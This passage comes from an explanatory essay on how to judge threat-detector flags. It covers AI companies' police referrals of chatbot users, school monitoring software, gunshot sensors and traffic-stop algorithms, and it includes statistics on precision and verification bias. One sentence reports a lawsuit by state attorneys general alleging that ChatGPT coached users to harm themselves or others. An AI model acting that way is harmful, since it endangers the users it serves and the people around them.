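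OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack, and the public learned of the earlier ban ten days after the killings. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user who never mentions a target, means or time can still count as an imminent risk. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account now.

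O'Leary dated the work on the looser criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the attack, although people often describe the criteria as a response to the killings. If the work did begin earlier, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but nothing in the letter suggests that it did. Solomon asked for something similar in March. He wanted the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

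### Pressure to report more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued him and the company. The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. In October, the attorneys general of eight US states also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

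One known miss can have this effect because the opposite mistake, reporting a harmless user, is hard to see. When a company misses an attacker, the victims and their families are known. A harmless user whom it reports may never learn why the police came, and a user whom it rightly leaves alone is not news. Ministers, judges and the public therefore hear far more about reports that a company failed to make than about reports it should not have made.

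People also judge a missed case knowing how it ended. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (1996), Susan and Gary LaBine gave people descriptions of therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. The patient and the therapist's actions were the same in each version, but only some readers learned that the patient later became violent. Those readers considered the violence more foreseeable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent, than readers who were not told of any violence.

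In the Tumbler Ridge case, hindsight also mixes evidence from different dates. Some of the most alarming material now public, including a photograph of a homemade ammunition magazine, dates from September 2025 or later, so nobody reviewing the first account in June could have seen it.

A decision not to refer a user to the police can be reasonable even if that user later commits an attack. If reviewers decline to refer 1,000 users who each have a 0.1% chance of committing an attack, they should expect about one attack. That case will look like an obvious mistake, even though every estimate was right. OpenAI has not published how many other accounts looked as alarming as the one flagged in June, or what their owners went on to do, so outsiders cannot judge how clear that flag was.

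The criticism doesn't rest entirely on hindsight, because some employees wanted to alert the authorities eight months before anyone knew the outcome. The police also had information that OpenAI lacked, from a history of mental health contacts with Van Rootselaar. A report that looked weak to OpenAI might have looked stronger to an officer who knew that history. Whether the police would have acted on it is unknown.

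### Three arrests after referrals

In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested After OpenAI*, he described waiting for her outside her gym and said he had bought three guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. After his arrest, he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. Under a plea deal, he avoided prison and a felony record but received eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic monitor.

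The case against Zhou rested partly on what he had typed to a chatbot, but he had also repeatedly called and texted the woman and sent her pictures of guns. His lawyer says he never owned any guns, so even a user who is harassing a real person may tell ChatGPT things that are untrue, and a reviewer who treats them as fact may be misled.

The second arrest rests on much less evidence, at least publicly. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she used Claude as a diary, according to the headline of a Cybernews report that Cheon and colleagues cite. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats assume another person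 received the threat or could have seen it, and that whether words written only to an AI qualify is a separate legal question.

OpenAI has offered the third case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Authorities in Brazil accuse a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), which relies on other news reports.

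His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence may be an answer to a question the chatbot asked, or a line in a story the user was writing with it. Cheon and colleagues want companies to hand over only the minimum necessary, which protects privacy, but an extract can look more threatening than the full conversation. The extract also passes from person to person, as the gun alert did at Kenwood High School.

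An arrest does not by itself show that a flag was right. Of the three users, only Zhou has admitted a crime.

### Mistakes over accounts

In another case, a reviewer allegedly overruled the detector. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, concerns a man who was stalking his former girlfriend. It alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day, a member of the safety team allegedly decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting.

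The woman reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. The man was arrested in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and was found incompetent to stand trial.

These are one side's claims. The woman has not seen the man's chat logs, and her lawyers relied on emails and on ChatGPT-written documents that he had sent her. If the claims are right, the label on the flag may have contributed to the error. A reviewer who asked only whether the man was planning to use a weapon of mass destruction might reasonably have said no and missed the danger he posed to particular people.

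Companies also close accounts that they should have left open. In the best-documented example, which Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The closure had also cut off his email and phone number, so the investigator could not reach him by either.

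Google had less discretion over reporting than OpenAI has with threats, because the law requires companies to report apparent child abuse. But the father's case shows that a wrongful suspension can remain in place after the suspicion that led to it has been cleared up. An appeal helps only if the company will consider evidence from outside the account, such as a police report or a doctor's message.

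### A calculation for a large chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. If a detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else, it produces 108 true flags and about 120,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

Now suppose staff review every flag and keep 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 97 planners and 1,200 harmless users remain. If the company refers them all, 7.5% of its referrals will be correct. At ten minutes a flag, the review would take 20,000 hours, or a week's work for 500 people.

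All of these rates are assumptions. The share of users planning an attack is especially uncertain, and it strongly affects how many referrals are correct. If it were one in a million, 45% of the referrals would be correct. With the original 120 planners, 45% would also be correct if reviewers passed on only 0.1% of the false flags.

Referrals added by loosening the criteria are much less likely to be correct than the first ones. Suppose reviewers kept 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. They would refer about five more planners and 4,800 more harmless users. Only about one in 900 of these extra referrals would be correct, compared with one in 13 under the stricter standard.

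### What OpenAI's count reveals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about 15 a week, while the example above produced almost 1,300 from a single pass through the users. OpenAI's process is much more selective than the one in the example. Its detector may raise fewer false flags, or its staff may reject more of them. OpenAI may also require such strong signs of danger that it leaves many real planners unreported.

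The count can't distinguish between these explanations. Each row below is consistent with exactly 200 referrals.

| Real planners among the 200 people referred | Precision | Planners among all users | Share of planners referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% | 200 | 90% |
| 180 | 90% | 1,800 | 10% |
| 18 | 9% | 20 | 90% |
| 18 | 9% | 180 | 10% |

To choose between the rows, a reader would need to know what the police found in each case and how many planners OpenAI did not refer. Rijo notes that the announcement omits the number of arrests, the countries involved, and figures for any earlier quarter, so the public can't tell whether the looser criteria have increased referrals.

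In November, Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. That describes the standard OpenAI applied but doesn't show how often its referrals were right. The inquiry also received a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI tools. Some attackers evidently go unreported, but the list doesn't show how many of the attackers in these cases a company had flagged beforehand.

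#### Published error rates

Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Theodore Christakis, which found that companies largely do not disclose the criteria, volumes and error rates of their police referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts for January to June 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports of child exploitation, but no count of referrals for violence and no error rates.

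OpenAI has released some accuracy figures for a different detector, which looks for images of child abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in early internal tests, the detector sent 48% fewer images to reviewers than the existing system while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were about twice as likely to be right. The last figure follows from the other two, since finding the same number of abusive images among about half as many flags doubles precision. The figures don't show whether precision rose from 2% to 4% or from 45% to 90%.

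Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The company has promised "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work but has not committed to particular measures.

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

The usual model for such a duty is a California case about a therapist. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. About two months later, he killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed that courts apply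 a narrow duty of this kind to AI companies, case by case.

#### The case for a duty

An AI company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and a potential victim can't ask for protection if she doesn't know she is in danger. A report alerts the police and lets them combine the conversation with what they already know. Closing the account does neither, and may only send the user elsewhere, as it did at Tumbler Ridge.

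Referring users to the police can be justified even when precision is low. By the cost rule given earlier, referring everyone who passes the first review in the example is worthwhile if a missed planner does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false report. Most people would accept that tradeoff when the threat is a school shooting and a false report leads to a polite conversation at the door. Under the looser standard, a miss would have to do nearly 900 times as much harm as a false report to justify the extra referrals, and some people would accept even that tradeoff to prevent eight deaths.

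This reasoning assumes that reporting a real planner prevents the attack. If reporting works only half the time, the 12 becomes about 25 and the 900 about 1,800. The police knew about Poddar, but he still killed Tarasoff, which is why a duty to protect a victim may require more than telling the police.

#### The case against over-reporting

A false report can harm the person reported, as the Kenwood case shows. A report from an AI company may seem more authoritative than a camera alert because it quotes the suspect's own words. A person who was joking or venting may lose a job or spend weeks in custody.

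Large numbers of reports can also hide the serious ones. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if it referred all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Reports of child abuse material are a closer comparison, because hate speech is far more common than credible threats. A 2024 study by Shelby Grossman and colleagues, which Cheon and colleagues cite, found that companies' reports had quality problems and that the police were overloaded.

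People confide thoughts to chatbots that they never act on, and some of them are looking for help. If they expect to be reported, they may stop talking, and this harm is the hardest to measure. The evidence about online behaviour is indirect. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, such as those about terrorism, fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, but people who read about terrorism are not necessarily like people who are tempted to commit it.

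Duty-to-warn laws for therapists provide a more direct test. In *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that introduced these laws at different times and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. The laws may have led dangerous patients to avoid treatment, or therapists to avoid treating them. Other differences between the states could also have contributed, and the figure does not apply to chatbots because they are not therapists. But it is a reason to doubt that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

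#### A narrower rule

Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would normally refer users to the police only when a human reviewer has found an imminent risk of serious harm to an identifiable target. Companies could make an exception when the user is visibly preparing an attack, for example by obtaining a weapon, even if the target or date is unclear. For lesser concerns, they would use warnings, account restrictions and offers of support. Prosecutors would need a court's approval to use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself.

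This rule might not have led to a report about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The public information about her first account concerns scenarios of gun violence, which may not have amounted to preparation. By September, her second account contained a photograph of a magazine she had made, alongside violent fantasies. OpenAI could have applied the exception then if it had recognised her as a user it had already banned. Better detection of returning users might therefore have been as effective as looser criteria, without adding thousands of harmless people to the reports.

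## What makes a flag right or wrong

OpenAI could make its count of more than 200 referrals far more informative by publishing what the police found. But it would first have to decide what a correct referral is. A referral could be correct because the user wrote the threat, because he meant it, or because he would have carried it out. Anyone with the chat log can check whether he wrote it, but we may never know whether he would have carried it out.

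### Kinds of claim

Detectors report very different things, and the evidence that would settle each one becomes available at a different time.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| This file matches a known virus | The file and the virus definition | Immediately |
| This login is unusual | Records of earlier logins | Immediately |
| This noise was a gunshot | Bullet casings, damage, a victim, a video | Within hours, while traces remain |
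| This person is preparing an attack | A written plan, a weapon, messages to others | When someone searches |
| This person will attack | The attack | On the day, or never |

People often act on a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the McAfee case, the Windows file matched the pattern in the virus definition, and the damage came from treating the match as proof of a virus. The detector that flagged the accounts clerk's 2 a.m. login as a likely account takeover was wrong, but it could have correctly reported from the same data that the login was unusual.

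### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues found that security analysts use the term "false positive" for several kinds of flag. They surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened. They then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee.

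The "99%" in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Nobody counted alarms to get that number. An incident responder at another SOC said that many alarms were benign triggers, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of a few people they reached through their own contacts.

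The flags that people call false positives fall into three groups:

- In a detector error, the reported event did not happen.
- In a benign trigger, the report is correct but the behaviour is harmless. One interviewee's example was a rule that finds outdated versions of Java. It is always right, but many companies knowingly keep old versions.
- In an unimportant threat, someone really is attacking but can't succeed, for instance by using an attack designed for Linux on a Windows computer.

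The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can correct a rule that makes errors. For benign triggers, they need to give the detector information about the organisation, such as its working hours. One analyst investigated a customer's network because it had no traffic on a Friday, then learned that the customer's staff did not work on Fridays. Software can often block unimportant threats automatically.

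Some flags fit two groups, depending on the claim. One SOC had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. DROP TABLE is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The alarm is a benign trigger if the claim is only that the words appeared, but a detector error if the claim is that an attack occurred, since there was none.

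#### Precision under three definitions

Precision at the Illinois research centre was 0.01% or 27%, depending on whether failed attacks counted as real threats. It can be much higher if benign triggers count as correct flags. The researchers left 24% of the alerts unexplained, so precision under each definition is a range. The table uses Yang and colleagues' counts for December 2020 to July 2022.

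| What counts as a correct flag | Precision if no unexplained alert was correct | Precision if all of them were |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 0.01% | 24% |
| Any attack, including failed ones | 27% | 51% |
| Any behaviour the rule was written to find | 76% | 100% |

The true figures for successful attacks are almost certainly near the bottom of their range, since the centre would have noticed if millions of alerts had been about real break-ins. The figures for the other two definitions are uncertain. A vendor could fairly say that at least 76% of these alerts were correct, and a manager that about one in 10,000 mattered. The vendor's figure helps an engineer decide whether the rules work, while the manager's is closer to what an analyst needs to know before disconnecting a server.

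### Weak substitutes for an outcome

Establishing an outcome independently of the detector is often slow and expensive, so evaluators tend to use something easier to count.

The easiest substitute for knowing whether a flag was right is the analyst's verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. In 2013, thieves stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's security software had detected the malware and a team in Bangalore had passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Anyone who labelled alarms by how analysts handled them would have recorded this correct alarm as false.

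Analysts' verdicts are a poor standard for judging a detector when threats are rare, even if most of the verdicts are right. Suppose that ten of 1,000 alerts are real and that analysts correctly judge 83% of the real alerts and 83% of the false ones. They will label about 177 alerts as real, but only about eight of those will be real threats. Measured against these labels, a perfect detector that flags the ten real threats and nothing else would appear to miss 95% of threats.

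An account ban has a similar weakness, because it shows only that the company believed its own flag, perhaps after a review. Automatic blocks can mislead in the same way. At the Illinois centre, the router blocked addresses only when alerts matched patterns in which the SOC had high confidence, so Yang and colleagues used the blocks to identify failed attacks. When they looked more closely, they found that about 39% of the blocked alerts were benign triggers.

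An arrest doesn't show that a flag was right if the flag led to the arrest. Police arrested Angela Lipps, Alain Vizcay Osorio and Jason Killinger after false face matches, and an evaluator who counted arrests as successes would score all three matches as correct. An arrest may also be for something other than what the detector reported.

A guilty plea doesn't prove that a flag was right, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. In 2010, police in Houston, Texas, found a white crumb in a car Amy Albritton was travelling in, and a roadside test indicated cocaine. She pleaded guilty and spent 21 days in jail, but a laboratory later found that the crumb was not an illegal drug. Ryan Gabrielson and Topher Sanders, who described her case for ProPublica in 2016, found more than 200 similar convictions in the same county. Even a truthful plea establishes only the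 offence it covers. Darren Zhou's plea established that he had made threats, but not that he would have killed anyone.

### The prevention problem

If a flagged user never attacks, the flag may have been false, or someone may have prevented the attack. Suppose a company refers 100 users to the police, and 40 of them would carry out attacks if nobody intervened. If the police stop 36 of those attacks, four take place. An evaluator who counts only the attacks that took place will put precision at 4%, although 40% of the referrals were right.

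The detector's measured precision falls as police prevent more of the attacks it flagged. If they stopped all 40, its precision would be measured as zero, the same as for a detector that had flagged 100 harmless people. A model trained on these results would learn to treat the warning signs of a real attacker as harmless.

The opposite mistake is to count every flag as a success when no harm follows. Gaggle, an American company whose software scans students' school accounts for signs of danger, has claimed that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself.

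Material published in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* after a public records request cites a survey in which users of student safety software estimated that it had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. About 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, or one in 5,000 over two years. The estimate therefore implies that, without the software, these schools would have had about 25 times as many suicides as expected from the national rate. Respondents may have been counting prevented attempts, which would be more believable because attempts are far more common than deaths. But most people who attempt suicide survive, so preventing an attempt usually doesn't mean preventing a death.

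#### Evidence of preparation

An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by asking whether a person was preparing an attack when someone intervened. A dated plan, a homemade bomb or a record of visits to the target is still evidence after the attack has been stopped. The US Secret Service relied on this kind of evidence in *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a study of 67 school attack plots that others had discovered in time.

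How much a piece of evidence helps depends on how often it also turns up among harmless people. In the earlier chatbot example, 7.5% of the users the company referred were planning an attack. Suppose police find a gun in the homes of 90% of planners and 30% of harmless users, a realistic share in the United States. Finding one triples the odds that a user is a real threat and raises the chance to about 20%. Now suppose that 30% of planners, but only one in 1,000 harmless users, have drawn up a plan with a place and a time. Finding such a plan multiplies the odds by 300 and raises the chance to 96%.

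If a user tells a chatbot that he has bought three guns, a receipt is evidence that he did, but repeating the message adds no evidence.

For a detector meant to find people in time to stop them, whether someone was preparing an attack is a fairer test than whether they attacked. Still, people sometimes abandon serious preparations, so a correct finding of preparation does not prove that an attack would have followed. Some attackers also use a kitchen knife and leave no preparation to find.

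### School alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Schools have a further difficulty because much of what they look for is distress, which may leave no physical evidence. The Associated Press found, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework.

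By the officials' standard, precision was a little over one-third, which is much better than for most of the detectors described so far. But the standard is loose. The officials considered about 400 incidents to be issues, which does not show that 400 students were in danger. Officials could also record a correct flag as a nonissue, because a student who is thinking about suicide may deny it when an administrator asks.

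Other flags are about things anyone could check at a glance. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, security guards took one Lawrence student out of class for questioning after she uploaded a photography portfolio. She later found that one picture was missing from her school account, and concluded that the software had flagged a portrait of two girls in tank tops. If she is right, the detector was plainly wrong, and looking at the picture would have shown that. Deleting a flagged picture from the student's account makes that check harder for her and for anyone who later reviews the case.

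The Lawrence Journal-World reported that students have sued the district in federal court, alleging that the monitoring amounts to searching everyone without suspicion. The district has since replaced Gaggle with another product, ManagedMethods, to save money. According to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the superintendent did not answer a question about how the two products compare. Few districts could answer it, because vendors rarely publish their false-alert rates and only schools that keep their own records can calculate them.

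### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

A gunshot is a physical event, which might make gunshot detectors easier to evaluate. ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect loud bangs and estimate where they came from. Software selects the sounds that resemble gunfire, and a company employee listens to each recording before alerting the police.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that sent officers to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021. The police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. If all 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome had also involved a gun crime, the share of all alerts would be 26%.

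ShotSpotter's maker claims that it detects gunshots, and police may find no evidence of a real one, so neither 9% nor 26% is the system's precision. The shooter may leave within a minute, and the bullet may hit nothing. If officers find evidence at half of the scenes where someone fired a gun, and none elsewhere, a 9.1% success rate means about 18% of alerts were right. If they find evidence at only one in ten of those scenes, the same rate means 91% of alerts were right.

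More than 1,000 of the 4,556 cases were for unlawful use or possession of a firearm. These are also weak confirmation, because the offense does not by itself show that anyone had just fired the gun.

The company said ShotSpotter was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). That figure came from a consultancy the company had hired, which counted an alert as correct unless police reported a mistake. If officers found nothing and made no such report, the alert counted as a gunshot under the company's method but as no evidence of a gun crime under the inspector general's.

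SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, argues in its reply, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that the report audited how police used the tool and that its data were incomplete. Both points are right. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, also said that the report was not about technological accuracy, according to EFF (2021). But incomplete data don't support the 97% figure either. The inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to the police, and the company's objections don't refute that conclusion.

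New York City's comptroller counted the doubtful cases separately in a later audit, published in 2024. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings (13%), decided that 47 alerts were unfounded (5%), and could not tell in the other 771 cases (82%). Precision was therefore between 13% and 95%. In a study of Chicago, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated that police took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent emergency calls after ShotSpotter's introduction. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

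#### From alerts to suspicion

Police also used the unconfirmed alerts as grounds for suspecting people. The inspector general read a sample of 72 street stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a case number with any alert. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. The inspector general could identify an arrest from only one of those ten stops.

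False alerts can become a false-positive cascade. If fireworks set off many alerts on one street, police may find a man walking there more suspicious, although none of the alerts had anything to do with him.

Arrests are a poor measure of whether an alert was right, as stops linked to particular alerts show. Officers made at least one stop after each of 1,056 alerts. They made an arrest after 244 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152, so at least 92 alerts led to an arrest but no gun. In one case, officers answering an alert about a single shot stopped a man walking out from beside a building and arrested him for possessing crack cocaine.

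### Traffic stops with a hidden reason

The Chicago records were incomplete, but they linked many stops to the alerts behind them. The US Border Patrol has deliberately kept that link out of the records, according to Tau and Burke's 2025 AP investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*.

The Border Patrol's cameras record number plates across much of the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents may then ask local police to stop a car. The police find a minor offence, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and give that as the reason for the stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops.

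In 2022, deputies near San Antonio, Texas, stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request. He had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. Deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The agents were right about his journey, so the Border Patrol's tip was a benign trigger if treated as a report of unusual travel, but it was false if treated as a report of smuggling.

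In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop and suggested that his truck might contain contraband. It did not, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who normally pay in cash. If flags were judged by arrests, this one would count as a success, even though prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and gave up their attempt to seize the cash and the truck.

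To calculate precision, an evaluator needs to know how many cars the Border Patrol flagged and what officers found in each. But the report of a fruitless stop may mention only speeding, so the evaluator can't count it as a false positive. Successful stops can also be missing from the record. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras. A defendant who doesn't know about a flag can't challenge it in court. Schott's lawyers learned how agents and deputies shared tips partly by recovering messages that a deputy had deleted from his phone.

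Without records, people rely on memory, and their accounts conflict. A former agent told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another region knew of no successful stop based on travel patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott found nothing and said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

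The agent and the deputy could both be reporting their experience honestly. Suppose police stop 1,000 flagged cars and find contraband in 100. If agents hear about all 100 successes but only 2% of the 900 failures, they will know of 118 stops with a success rate of 85%, although the true rate is 10%.

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses the technology under strict rules and cannot describe specific operations for national security reasons. The government may now be using other kinds of data in the same way. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a September 2026 report by Military.com about a program that analyses Americans' finances to flag drivers for traffic stops.

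An evaluator could test such programs without making camera locations public. The agency would have to log every flag before the stop and record the result afterwards, including when officers found nothing, and then let a court or an inspector general read the log.

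## How to measure false alarms and missed threats

A complete log of the cars that the Border Patrol flagged would show how often its flags were right, but not how many smugglers drove past the cameras without being flagged. Measuring missed threats requires examining cases that the detector did not flag.

### Checking only the flagged cases

Checking flags is enough to estimate precision if the evaluator checks all of them or a random sample. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 accounts, 40 of which belong to attackers. An analyst who has time to check only 200 picks those that look most suspicious and finds all 40. She would estimate precision at 20%, but it is 2%. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a paper on medical tests, estimates of precision are unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the follow-up check, but not if doctors also consider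 other information about the patient.

Estimating sensitivity requires checking unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. If nobody checks the unflagged cases, every known threat is one the detector flagged, so the detector appears to miss nothing. Checking only a few of them still makes sensitivity look too high. This is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

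*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains the correction with an imaginary cancer scan.

| Scan result | Patients | Patients biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the 400 with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's method applies the cancer rate in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, for an estimated 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, for an estimated 50 among all 400.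 The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

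A related error arises when flagged and unflagged cases get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on a weaker check. In threat detection, if police search the homes of flagged users but a reviewer only rereads the chats of unflagged ones, hidden weapons will turn up only in the first group, and the detector will look more sensitive than it is.

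### An audit of a million accounts

An online service has 1,000,000 accounts. Its detector flags 2,000 of them. Investigators check all 2,000 and confirm 40 threats, so precision is 2%. They then check 5,000 accounts drawn at random from the 998,000 unflagged ones and find one threat.

At a rate of one threat per 5,000 accounts, 998,000 accounts would contain about 200 threats. The detector has therefore caught about 40 of 240 threats, a sensitivity of about 17%.

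That estimate rests on a single account, so the audit shows that the detector misses some threats but gives little indication of how many. Another random sample might easily have contained none or three such accounts. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from about 5 to about 1,100 missed threats, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 89% down to about 3.5%.

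Finding no threats in a random sample of unflagged items doesn't prove that the detector missed none. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in *n*. After 5,000 clean checks, there could still be about 600 missed threats per million unflagged items.

Checking more accounts narrows the interval, but slowly. If the investigators checked 50,000 accounts and found ten threats, the estimate would still be 17%, with an interval of about 10% to 29%. At ten minutes an account, this would take more than 8,000 hours, and the investigators would have to look through the private affairs of 50,000 people whom nobody suspects.

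Investigators' mistakes matter more than usual in such an audit. If they wrongly confirm one harmless account in 5,000 as a threat, they will report the same 17% even if the detector misses nothing. Every threat they find among the unflagged accounts should therefore get a second, separate check.

#### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most detectors score every case, and missed threats are often more common just below the threshold than far below it. The investigators can use this to learn more from the same 5,000 checks.

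Suppose 25,000 unflagged accounts scored just under the threshold and 973,000 scored well under it. Investigators check 2,500 from each group and find 18 threats in the first and none in the second. Because they checked one in ten accounts in the first group, each threat they found represents ten, which gives an estimated 180 missed threats and a sensitivity of 18%. Without this weighting they would badly misjudge the total, because the first group makes up half the sample but only about 2.5% of unflagged accounts.

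The 18 findings give an interval of about 107 to 285 missed threats near the threshold. Sensitivity is therefore unlikely to exceed 27%, whereas the simple random sample allowed values up to 89%. The lower limit on sensitivity has not improved, because by the rule of three, 2,500 clean checks in the larger, low-scoring group are compatible with nearly 1,200 more missed threats, which would put sensitivity at about 3%. The investigators can narrow the range to between 12% and 27% only if they have another reason to believe that nearly all low-scoring accounts are harmless.

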